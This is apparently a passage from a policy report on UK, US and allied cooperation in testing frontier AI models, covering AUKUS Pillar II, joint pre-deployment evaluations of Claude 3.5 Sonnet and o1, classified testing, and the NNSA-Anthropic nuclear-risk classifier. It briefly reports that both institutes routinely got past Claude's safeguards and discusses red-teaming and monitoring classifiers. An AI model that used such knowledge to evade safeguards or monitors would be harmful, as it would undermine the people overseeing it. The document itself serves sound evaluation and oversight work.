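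Officials and some analysts think Pillar II is succeeding. The 2023 CSIS brief treated Upavon as proof that the partners had turned political rhetoric into practical results. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities* presents the drone project as a sign of "maturity and momentum", and the British defence secretary, John Healey, said in May that AUKUS "is delivering for our security and for our economy". Critics sometimes underestimate the strength of this case. Within two years of the announcement, scientists had exchanged working AI models, and within three, the governments had removed licensing requirements that had frustrated companies for much longer. Research partnerships often take years to produce equipment that soldiers can use.

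But most of this evidence concerns preparation. On the pact's fifth anniversary, Edel (2026) argued in *AUKUS Turns Five* that the partners had built the "scaffolding" for deterrence and now had to prove that it could bear weight. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a December brief from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Bryce Barros likewise credited Pillar II with important mechanisms for cooperation, but warned that successful experiments do not by themselves equip anyone. Barros proposed judging Pillar II by how well equipment meets agreed military needs and how long it takes to reach its first users. By that standard the AI work is unproven, because the partners have not published evidence that the models from the trials are in regular service. The drone project will be easier to judge because it has a delivery date.

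### Talks on new members

In April 2024 the three defence ministers said they were considering Japan as a partner in Pillar II. That September the leaders added that they were consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. The governments had in mind cooperation on particular projects, well short of full membership. Japan and South Korea have held formal consultations with an interest in maritime technology, according to the University of Navarra's *Almost five years into AUKUS*. But the ministers' joint statement from their May 2026 meeting did not mention any new partner. In April the British Defence Committee had recommended that the three countries shelve the idea for now and concentrate on getting results among themselves.

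The four candidates start from different positions.

| Country | Member of TTCP | Member of the Network | Position under American arms export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Has an older exemption of its own and faster licensing |
| New Zealand | Yes | No | Outside the AUKUS exemption |
| Japan | No | Yes | Outside the AUKUS exemption |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Outside the AUKUS exemption |

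Even if all three leaders invited a new country to join, it would not get the same access as Britain or Australia, because the 2023 law created the exemption for those two alone. When companies asked the State Department to include Canada, it replied that the law did not allow this. The department also refused a proposed open licence that would have let companies pass unclassified items on to NATO and Five Eyes partners in support of AUKUS. Japan could therefore join a Pillar II project and still need an American licence for much of the technical data, unless Congress changed the law again.

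A new group has good reasons to stay small. Each extra member brings another set of security rules and another government that can object, and the three existing members have not yet solved their own problems. But delaying new members would hurt AI institutes that copy the model, because Japan, Canada and South Korea already belong to the Network and could contribute to its tests today. If Britain and the United States first built a private arrangement for evaluations and planned to admit these countries later, they might wait for years. It would be safer for the original agreement to set the terms for admitting them, including which material they could receive from the start.

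## The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In the autumn of 2024 the British and American AI institutes jointly tested two unreleased American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both tests came within nine months of the agreement that set up the partnership. The AUKUS partners, by comparison, waited almost three years for export rules that let them share technical data routinely. The institutes could move faster because the developers had consented and many of the institutes' test items were already public.

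### The April 2024 memorandum

The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises it. The two institutes intended to

- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- test at least one publicly accessible model together;
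- collaborate on technical research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across all their activities, in line with national laws, regulations and contracts.

The memorandum's promise to share information was broad, but it had broad exceptions for national laws and contracts, which protected classified information and anything an institute had agreed with a developer to keep confidential. It made no exception for information that was dangerous but neither classified nor confidential, though an institute could still refuse to share it because the memorandum only stated an intention to share. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, added that the countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Both governments also promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries.

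Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Under the partnership, UK AISI had tested a near-final version and passed its results to US CAISI, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. Companies seldom disclosed such tests at the time. Hersey (2024) reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* that UK AISI was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

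US CAISI announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The center also planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

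### How the institutes divided the work

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their technical report on it on 19 November. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they then called themselves, covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their report on that model on 18 December. It covered the same areas except safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

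Each institute ran its own tests, so the work was less joint than the titles of the reports suggest, but the two consulted each other on methods and on how to interpret the findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the tests "separate but complementary". Testing separately made it unlikely that a flaw in one institute's tasks would mislead both, and neither institute had to give the other its test items.

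To test hacking, US CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions. In each, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. UK AISI used 47 challenges of the same type, 32 of which its own staff and outside experts had written privately. Its reviewers graded each challenge by skill level, from no skill to that of a well-resourced nation state.

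For software and AI development, US CAISI gave the models nine public tasks that involved improving a machine-learning system. UK AISI used 14 sets of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. It had adapted just over half of them from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. US CAISI's biology test was LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. PhD-level experts had already answered the questions, so the testers had a human score for comparison. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

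Both institutes tried to make Claude answer harmful requests. US CAISI used publicly known methods, and UK AISI added some of its own. Each routinely got past the version of the safeguards it tested, which was consistent with earlier research on other models.

The institutes used similar harnesses, and US CAISI ran its hacking and machine-learning tests on Inspect, a testing platform built by UK AISI. UK AISI had already released Inspect as open-source software, according to its *Fourth progress report*, so US CAISI could obtain it without a special channel, as could an institute in any other country.

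### The scores

The institutes compared each new model with publicly available ones to see whether it would help an attacker more than those models already did. They compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although not every test included all three. For o1, they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
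|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning system (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

A hacking challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. In the machine-learning test, 0% is the performance of the unimproved system and 100% is the best human result. The summary of the o1 report gives o1's score on the apprentice-level challenges as 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%, which is probably correct.

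In biology, Claude slightly outperformed human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. It roughly matched them at reading tables and did worse in the other three categories. o1 also matched the experts on tables and generally fell short elsewhere. But when US CAISI asked o1 each question about molecular cloning 20 times and took the most common answer, it reached the experts' level on those questions too.

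Many of the differences between models are too small to mean much. At apprentice level, Claude solved only one more of the 14 challenges than its predecessor. Claude's machine learning score fell from 57% in the first report to 49% in the second, after US CAISI changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one, but the drop is within the margin of error. The clearest advance was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model did. All these scores are now out of date. Claude and o1 failed every British task in attack planning and execution above the non-expert level, whereas the leading models of 2026 can carry out long attacks on computer networks.

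### Limits of the tests

The institutes warned readers not to treat either report as a judgment of whether the model was safe to release. They had access for a limited period and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so users with more time or money could probably get better results. They had also tuned their harnesses mainly to the two versions of Claude, which may have disadvantaged the OpenAI models in the first exercise.

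The o1 test had a more serious problem: the early version OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers. The institutes had to change their prompts and add ways to recover from errors. Even so, o1 succeeded in only 24% of attempts at a set of British tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, compared with 73% for o1-preview. A fault in the test version may explain much of that gap. UK AISI concluded that it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's hacking ability.

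Neither report dealt with the worst threats. The British hacking suite had only two expert-level tasks and none at the level of a nation state, and it did not cover knowledge of critical infrastructure. US CAISI's biology questions concerned ordinary research and excluded knowledge of biological weapons. The center said it was still uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk. It could publish these results freely partly because they left the most sensitive question unanswered.

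### What the public reports left out

UK AISI's biology findings are the most important omission. In both reports the institute said only that it was not publishing them "at this time". The most likely reason is the risk of misuse, but the findings may also be classified if the tests drew on secret knowledge of weapons. Company confidentiality is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic did not stop the institutes from publishing unflattering results about its safeguards.

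The true reason determines whether UK AISI could show the findings privately to an institute outside Five Eyes, such as Japan's, without a security agreement. The institutes did not say whether US CAISI saw the findings, but they did say they worked together on interpretation, which suggests that it may have.

| What the reports left out | Probable reason | Basis for this view |
|---|---|---|
| British biology findings | Misuse, or possibly state classification | Inference |
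| Most of the content of the private hacking challenges | Leakage into training data; misuse | UK AISI mentioned the first; the second is inference |
| Names of several methods used against Claude's safeguards | Misuse | Inference |
| Complete records of the models' attempts | Misuse | Inference |
| Separate opinions of American security experts on o1 | State classification or misuse | Inference |
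| Length and detailed terms of access to the models | Company confidentiality | Inference |

The American security experts came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles communications intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. They read records of the models' attempts at the public Cybench challenges. US CAISI asked them how realistic the challenges were and what each model's performance implied for real attacks. The records were probably not secret, but an NSA expert who calls a task realistic may be comparing it with secret operations, so the expert's opinion could need more protection than the records. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

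Some gaps probably have nothing to do with secrecy. The institutes received a version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, so trying to break its safeguards would have revealed little about the finished product.

Timing also limited what the public could learn. The institutes gave each company initial findings before it released its model, but users had the upgraded Claude for four weeks and o1 for 13 days before the institutes published their reports. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its safety report on o1 but did not include the results.

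### Joint work after 2024

The partnership continued after the change of administration in Washington and moved towards testing safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with both institutes, which had looked for weaknesses in the companies' products and reported them for the companies to fix. This work was probably more useful to the developers than a list of scores, because it led to specific changes. But it was harder for outsiders to check, since the companies described it themselves and could not safely publish every detail.

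The same month, the British and American governments signed a wider technology agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal. It named the two institutes as partners and promised work on measurement and standards, better understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanges of staff, which were already in the 2024 memorandum. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal over trade disagreements, including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Its status since then is uncertain. The suspension did not necessarily stop the institutes from working together, because the 2024 memorandum was a separate document, but it showed that a dispute unrelated to AI testing could disrupt the political agreement around them.

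It is also uncertain whether the institutes have issued a joint report in 2026. Both have tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2, but they could have done that without cooperating. US CAISI has decided to stop publishing some of its own reports, so the public record is weak evidence of whether the two still cooperate. They could be exchanging results privately.

### What made the sharing possible

Company consent mattered most. Each institute received the models under its own agreements with leading developers, so neither had to lend the other a model it did not own. The institutes needed permission only to discuss and publish their findings. This avoided the ownership problem that would trouble joint tests of closed models under The Technical Cooperation Program. The arrangement relied on goodwill, a weakness that became important in September 2026, when the White House made a request about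 foreign access to American models.

The institutes also had compatible skills, although Britain was ahead at first. By May 2024 UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and was planning an office in San Francisco. In an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Donelan said the agreement let the Americans "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their own institute. By the autumn US CAISI could run a full set of tests itself and draw on government experts in hacking and biology. Each side could therefore understand the other's results well enough to question them.

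The role of existing security ties is harder to establish. *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests*, a news story reposted by The Digital Insider, claims that the governments modelled the partnership on cooperation between the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ. The official announcements mention only the "special relationship". Decades of intelligence sharing probably made officials trust one another more, and would have given them a secure way to discuss the British biology findings. But the published American tests used public questions, and neither report required a clearance to read. Security ties may have helped the partnership start quickly, but most of its published work did not technically require them.

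### Whether a third country could have joined

Nothing in the published summary of the memorandum barred a third country, and both governments had promised to work with others. A third institute could have run LAB-Bench or Cybench on the new models, using Inspect, if Anthropic and OpenAI had given it access. It would not have needed to see Britain's private challenges, because the two partners kept their tests separate.

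Singapore came closest to joining these tests. That same autumn, between October and November 2024, its institute worked with the British and American institutes to test Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that they could test without the developer's permission. Their technical experts met every week. They tested the model on mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge. NIST acknowledged that some of the tests were probably too easy for current models, but the aim was to learn how to run a joint test.

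Canada had the advantage of belonging to Five Eyes, and UK AISI had announced a partnership with the Canadian AI Safety Institute by May 2024. But Canada did not formally launch its institute until November, after Anthropic had released the upgraded Claude. Compatible security clearances would not have given Canada access to the model in any case.

The companies had good reason to keep the group small. If another government had joined, more people would have known about an unreleased product, and another team would have asked for technical help during a short testing period. The institutes could have reduced this burden by inviting a third country to help design the tests and interpret the results without direct access to the model, but they would still have needed the developer's consent to share results before release. A third country mainly lacked an agreement with the companies for the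 public part of the work, though it might also have needed a security agreement with the British government for the British biology findings.

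## Classified testing of AI models in the United States and Britain

The published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 left open the most sensitive question, which is how much a model could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. Answering it sometimes requires classified information. The United States has assigned the classified testing mainly to its intelligence and nuclear weapons agencies, while US CAISI leads the unclassified tests. Britain relies more on a single institute, which works with defence scientists and the intelligence agencies.

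### How a test can give away a secret

If a model described how to assemble a nuclear bomb, a physicist could check much of the answer against textbooks. But published sources leave out some details of weapon design and are wrong about others, so only someone who knows how real weapons work could check the rest. The marked answer would be as sensitive as the design itself, because the mark would confirm that the design works. Even the list of questions could help a bomb-maker by showing which steps the government considers difficult.

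A test of an AI model can reveal secrets. For example, an intelligence agency may know of a flaw in a common product and use it to spy abroad. Asking a model to find the flaw would be a realistic test of hacking, but anyone who saw the test would learn about the flaw, and the manufacturer could then repair it. A biological test could reveal the step at which amateurs usually fail, or which pathogens a country's defences would miss.

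Classified questions also limit where a test can run. A closed model normally runs on servers that its developer controls, which receive every question and may store it. Testers with classified questions need the model on a secure system that the government has approved, so the developer has to trust the government with a copy of a valuable product. Even when every question is harmless, the record of a test may be restricted if the model's answers include information about weapon design that falls under the Atomic Energy Act.

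### The American plan of 2024

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. It made US CAISI the government's main contact for AI developers and divided the testing by subject. All of the testing was voluntary for the companies.

| Risk | Lead on unclassified tests | Lead on classified tests |
|---|---|---|
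| Hacking | US CAISI | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Chemical and biological weapons | US CAISI | Undecided; three agencies were to write a plan |
| Models acting on their own | US CAISI | None named |

The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests through its AI Security Center, which it had set up in 2023. The tests were to measure how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

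The Energy Department was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. It needed facilities that could test models against secret weapons data and intelligence on threats, and a quick, lawful way to move companies' closed models into them. Testers would run automated tests and question the models directly. They had to finish their first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right level of classification. They would test it as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow subject). Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that an ordinary user would not see but that someone who stole the model's weights could exploit.

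Plans for chemical and biological tests were less advanced. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and US CAISI had until May 2025 to write a roadmap, in which they had to consider how to prevent anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. This worry was reasonable because the Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of such weapons, and a foreign government that heard about secret experiments on AI and pathogens could not easily tell whether their purpose was defensive.

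US CAISI was supposed to connect the secret and open parts of the system. Any agency that tested a model had to send US CAISI the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, US CAISI would tell the developer. The agencies also had to report to the president each year, but the memorandum did not require them to publish anything.

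Biden left office before any of the deadlines for classified testing arrived, so the Trump administration had to decide how much of the plan to carry out. It is unclear whether the NSA met its deadline or whether anyone finished the biological roadmap.

### The TRAINS taskforce

US CAISI set up a taskforce on 20 November 2024 to bring the agencies together. It is called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members:

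- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's chief AI office;
- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories that belong to it;
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

US CAISI chairs the taskforce. Members develop test methods, assess risks together and carry out red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. Their remit includes weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

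The ten members of the Network held their first meeting in San Francisco on the day US CAISI announced TRAINS, and NIST's *FACT SHEET* covered both. It reported that the members had agreed that assessments of AI risk should be transparent and reproducible. A classified assessment is neither transparent nor reproducible for a country that is not allowed to read it. The fact sheet did not explain how the United States would reconcile classified testing with the Network's agreement.

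### US CAISI and the NSA since 2025

The Trump administration renamed the institute US CAISI in June 2025 and kept it in charge of unclassified tests. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Biden's memorandum had also mentioned autonomous models and civil rights.

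In May 2026 US CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often gave US CAISI models with weakened or removed safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies could join the tests. The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", which shows that the companies had accepted classified tests in principle, but not that any had taken place. US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, and did not say whether any were classified.

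Within weeks the White House began to limit the institute's public role. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. The officials had also told it to take down the May announcement, according to the Journal's story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The announcement is on NIST's website, so US CAISI either restored it or never removed it. The story also reported that a new national security memorandum named security officials in its section on AI threats but not US CAISI.

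The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required several agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They had until 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers in the voluntary scheme are then expected to let the government use it for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

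The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that this gave the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA's authority has grown considerably since the 2024 plan, under which it was one of several agencies that sent their results to US CAISI. In August its deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

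### Britain's single institute

The British government has not published a comparable division of work. UK AISI had close links to the intelligence agencies from the start. The advisory board of the taskforce that preceded it included the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser.

UK AISI set out its confidentiality policy in its approach to evaluations, published in February 2024. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. This risk comes mainly from developers, who could train a model to do well on questions they had seen. UK AISI would also publish only selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Because the policy combines commercial, scientific and state secrecy, readers could not tell which of the three kept the British biology findings out of the joint reports on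 Claude and o1.

The institute had published biology results before. In May 2024 it reported how five leading models had done on more than 600 private, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology. Several models performed about as well as people with PhD-level training. UK AISI identified the models only by colours and did not release the questions. A general ban on publishing biology results therefore does not explain its silence that autumn. The later tests may have been more sensitive, or the institute may not have wanted to attach such results to a named product.

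When the government renamed UK AISI in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose scientists at Porton Down study defences against chemical and biological weapons. The institute would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The government did not say what they would test together or at what level of secrecy.

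UK AISI's job advertisements have required only basic vetting for most posts, with a preference for people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and higher clearance for some roles. A counter-terrorism check does not normally give someone access to secret files, so most of the institute's testers probably work on unclassified material, and a smaller cleared group or the defence laboratory probably handles the rest.

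The British arrangement has an advantage over the American one because people in the same institute can compare the secret and open results and decide how much to publish, whereas US CAISI depends on other agencies to send it their findings. But outsiders have less idea of who did the secret work in Britain.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

On 21 August 2025 NNSA and the AI developer Anthropic announced a tool that applied secret knowledge outside government. The tool is a classifier, an AI system that sorts material into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. It is designed to detect signs that someone is using Anthropic's model, Claude, to develop a nuclear weapon, without flagging harmless conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

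NNSA had begun testing Claude in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the tests public that November. After a year of red-teaming in a secure environment, NNSA wrote a list of "nuclear risk indicators" at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, much as intelligence agencies put a shorter version of a report below a tearline. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the company then built the classifier from this list.

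Both sides had something to protect.

| Party | What it shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Risk indicators, example prompts and its opinion of the test results | The classified knowledge behind the indicators |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude, invented test prompts and the classifier's scores on them | Its users' conversations |

Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on invented prompts because NNSA could not share classified examples of dangerous questions and Anthropic did not want to share real conversations. Anthropic used NNSA's example prompts to generate new dangerous and harmless ones, then ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the system, and they repeated the process. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

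In these tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures are impressive, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary use than they seem. Together they imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

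Even a low rate of false alarms matters because real attempts to build a bomb are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 100 harmless conversations and 9 or 10 dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the two sets were similar, the test was easier than real use would be.

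The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged some users who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified their conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, which was a useful blind test because they did not know it was running. Anthropic did not publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for real conversations.

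Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are mostly large American developers, so that any AI company could build something similar in partnership with NNSA. It is unclear whether other companies would receive the list of indicators, the classifier, or only advice on how to build one. The announcement did not mention foreign governments or AI institutes. A foreign company would presumably need NNSA's agreement before it could see the indicators.

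The method could still be useful to the institutes. A list of warning signs can be much less sensitive than the knowledge behind it, because it helps people recognise a dangerous conversation without telling them the right answers. Government biologists and cyber specialists could write similar lists. An institute without access to the secrets could then partly test the resulting classifier. For example, Japanese nuclear engineers could supply thousands of harmless conversations from their work and ask Anthropic how many the classifier flagged. But they couldn't measure how many dangerous conversations it missed unless someone told them which questions were dangerous.

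### Limits on sharing results abroad

American law is strictest about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act allows the government to share information on weapon design only with allies that have made substantial progress towards their own nuclear weapons. Britain qualifies, and the two countries have exchanged such information under a Mutual Defence Agreement since 1958. The other Five Eyes members, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, do not qualify. They can receive some other nuclear information for purposes such as defence planning, but the United States cannot share an AI test with them if it reveals weapon design.

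The ordinary rules on clearances, markings and consent apply to other classified results. Biden's memorandum added no specific rule on whether AI institutes abroad could see them. It did require the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to review "barriers to sharing AI models and related insights with allies and partners", but as part of a review of their own use of AI. The clause on classified benchmarking in Trump's order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not mention allied governments, but it does not forbid officials to share with them either.

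Accounts of what happens in practice rest mostly on inference. The NSA and GCHQ already exchange most of their communications intelligence, so test results on hacking probably reach Britain through that channel. GCHQ might then need the NSA's approval before giving them to UK AISI, and UK AISI would need it before telling anyone else. NNSA could lawfully discuss nuclear results with cleared British weapons scientists, but there is no public confirmation that it has. Institutes in countries such as Japan and Singapore probably receive very little of this material.

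### Checking results that outsiders cannot see

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items and the marked answers. Publishing correct answers about bomb design would do more harm than most of the models NNSA tests. If NNSA relied only on public knowledge, it could mistake a convincing but useless answer for a dangerous one, or the reverse. Secret questions are also less likely to end up in a model's training data, and developers may be more willing to lend a model without safeguards to people who are used to guarding secrets.

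Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Readers of the public report on o1 could see the inconsistent scores and the warning about a faulty test version, and discount the results. Few people could notice a similar problem in a classified test, and those who did might not be free to discuss it.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the 2026 order makes this worse because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outsider with the right expertise can catch errors. The NSA also has an interest in the outcome beyond safety, because it collects intelligence by breaking into foreign networks and would benefit from early access to a model that is good at hacking. Outsiders cannot judge how much this interest affects its decisions.

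Developers provide a partial check because they test their own models and would probably object to an NSA assessment that differed greatly from theirs, if the agency showed it to them. But a company that wants to release its model quickly has a reason to challenge high scores and accept low ones.

The Federation proposes bringing in research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. They would assess the evaluation standards, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The federal government uses a similar procedure to approve cloud computing services. The Federation concedes that this would take extra time and money.

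This is a sensible way to catch technical errors, and the NSA would not have to reveal its tests to anyone without a clearance. Foreign governments would give more weight to a separate test by cleared British scientists, because the Defense Department sponsors these centres. Britain and the United States could each test the same model with their own secret questions and publish whether they reached the same conclusion, much as they tested Claude and o1 separately. Agreement would not prove that they were right, since the two countries share much of their intelligence, but they would be more likely to notice an error in one country's questions.

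The agencies could also publish more about how they test without releasing the questions. They could say how many tasks a model attempted, how human experts did on the same tasks, who reviewed the marking and how uncertain the scores were. None of this would tell an attacker how to build a weapon. In June, however, White House officials reportedly told US CAISI to stop publishing assessments it had previously been free to release. Protecting weapons secrets is an unlikely reason, since the institute leads only unclassified evaluations.

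## The International Network of AI institutes

While the United States and Britain were arranging secret tests of AI models, they were also founding a group that works mostly in the open. Governments agreed on the idea in Seoul in May 2024, and ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) in San Francisco that November. The members have run three joint tests, the first just before the launch, and published guidance on how to evaluate models. Almost all of this work used test questions that anyone can download.

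### From Seoul to San Francisco

On 21 May 2024, governments signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety". They hoped their institutes would reach a common understanding of AI safety and develop compatible methods. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that they set no specific goals or procedures. Under the statement, cooperation "may include" shared research, resources and evaluations, so a government could sign without committing to any of them.

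Italy and Germany signed the statement but did not become founding members in their own right. In September, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Kenya would be the last founding member.

The members adopted a short mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they planned to work in four areas:

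- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, sharing the most relevant results "as appropriate";
- testing, which might include joint exercises and sharing the results of members' own evaluations "as appropriate";
- guidance, such as shared approaches to interpreting tests, "where appropriate";
- inclusion of countries in all regions, by sharing information and technical tools "where appropriate".

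The members therefore qualified their promise in all four areas with the phrase "as appropriate", which is much looser than the rules that defence partners use. A notice on a TTCP report states whose consent readers need before passing it on, and the AUKUS exemption comes with a list of excluded technology. "As appropriate" does not specify which material is sensitive or who decides. Each institute can decide for itself and need not tell the others whether it refused because of a law, a contract with a developer or the danger of the information.

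Because the network's mission statement was loose, ten members with very different secrecy laws could agree to it within six months in 2024. But it created no secure channel or procedure for handling classified information, so members that wanted to exchange secrets would have to use other agreements.

Participants at the San Francisco meeting allocated more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024). Deepfakes and similar content are a suitable subject for an open group because members can study them without knowing anything about weapons.

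### Members inside and outside Five Eyes

Four of the ten members belong to Five Eyes: Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other six are the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member.

Members did not need a working institute to join, and Australia, France and Kenya joined through other government offices. France has since set up the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and Australia now has an AI Safety Institute. The membership has not changed since the launch, and the mission statement has no procedure for admitting new members.

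India is the most notable non-member among the countries that work closely with the Network's members. It announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025 and hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where the Network planned to meet, but it was not on the member list that UK AISI published in July 2026. It is unclear whether India has asked to join. The Network's joint tests have covered two Indian languages, Telugu and Hindi, using speakers the existing members could find.

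### The first joint test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise, a test of Llama 3.1 405B, in autumn 2024, with advice from the other members. The scores in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* show how much the testers' choices affected the results.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
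| School mathematics, share correct | 96.2% (89.9% before correction) | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

An F1 score gives credit for including the right words in an answer and deducts for including wrong ones.

In mathematics, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question, and Singapore and the United States used the same eight. Singapore's first score was still more than six points below the American one. The teams exchanged their code and records of the model's answers, then read the records together. They found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After they corrected these differences, the gap almost disappeared.

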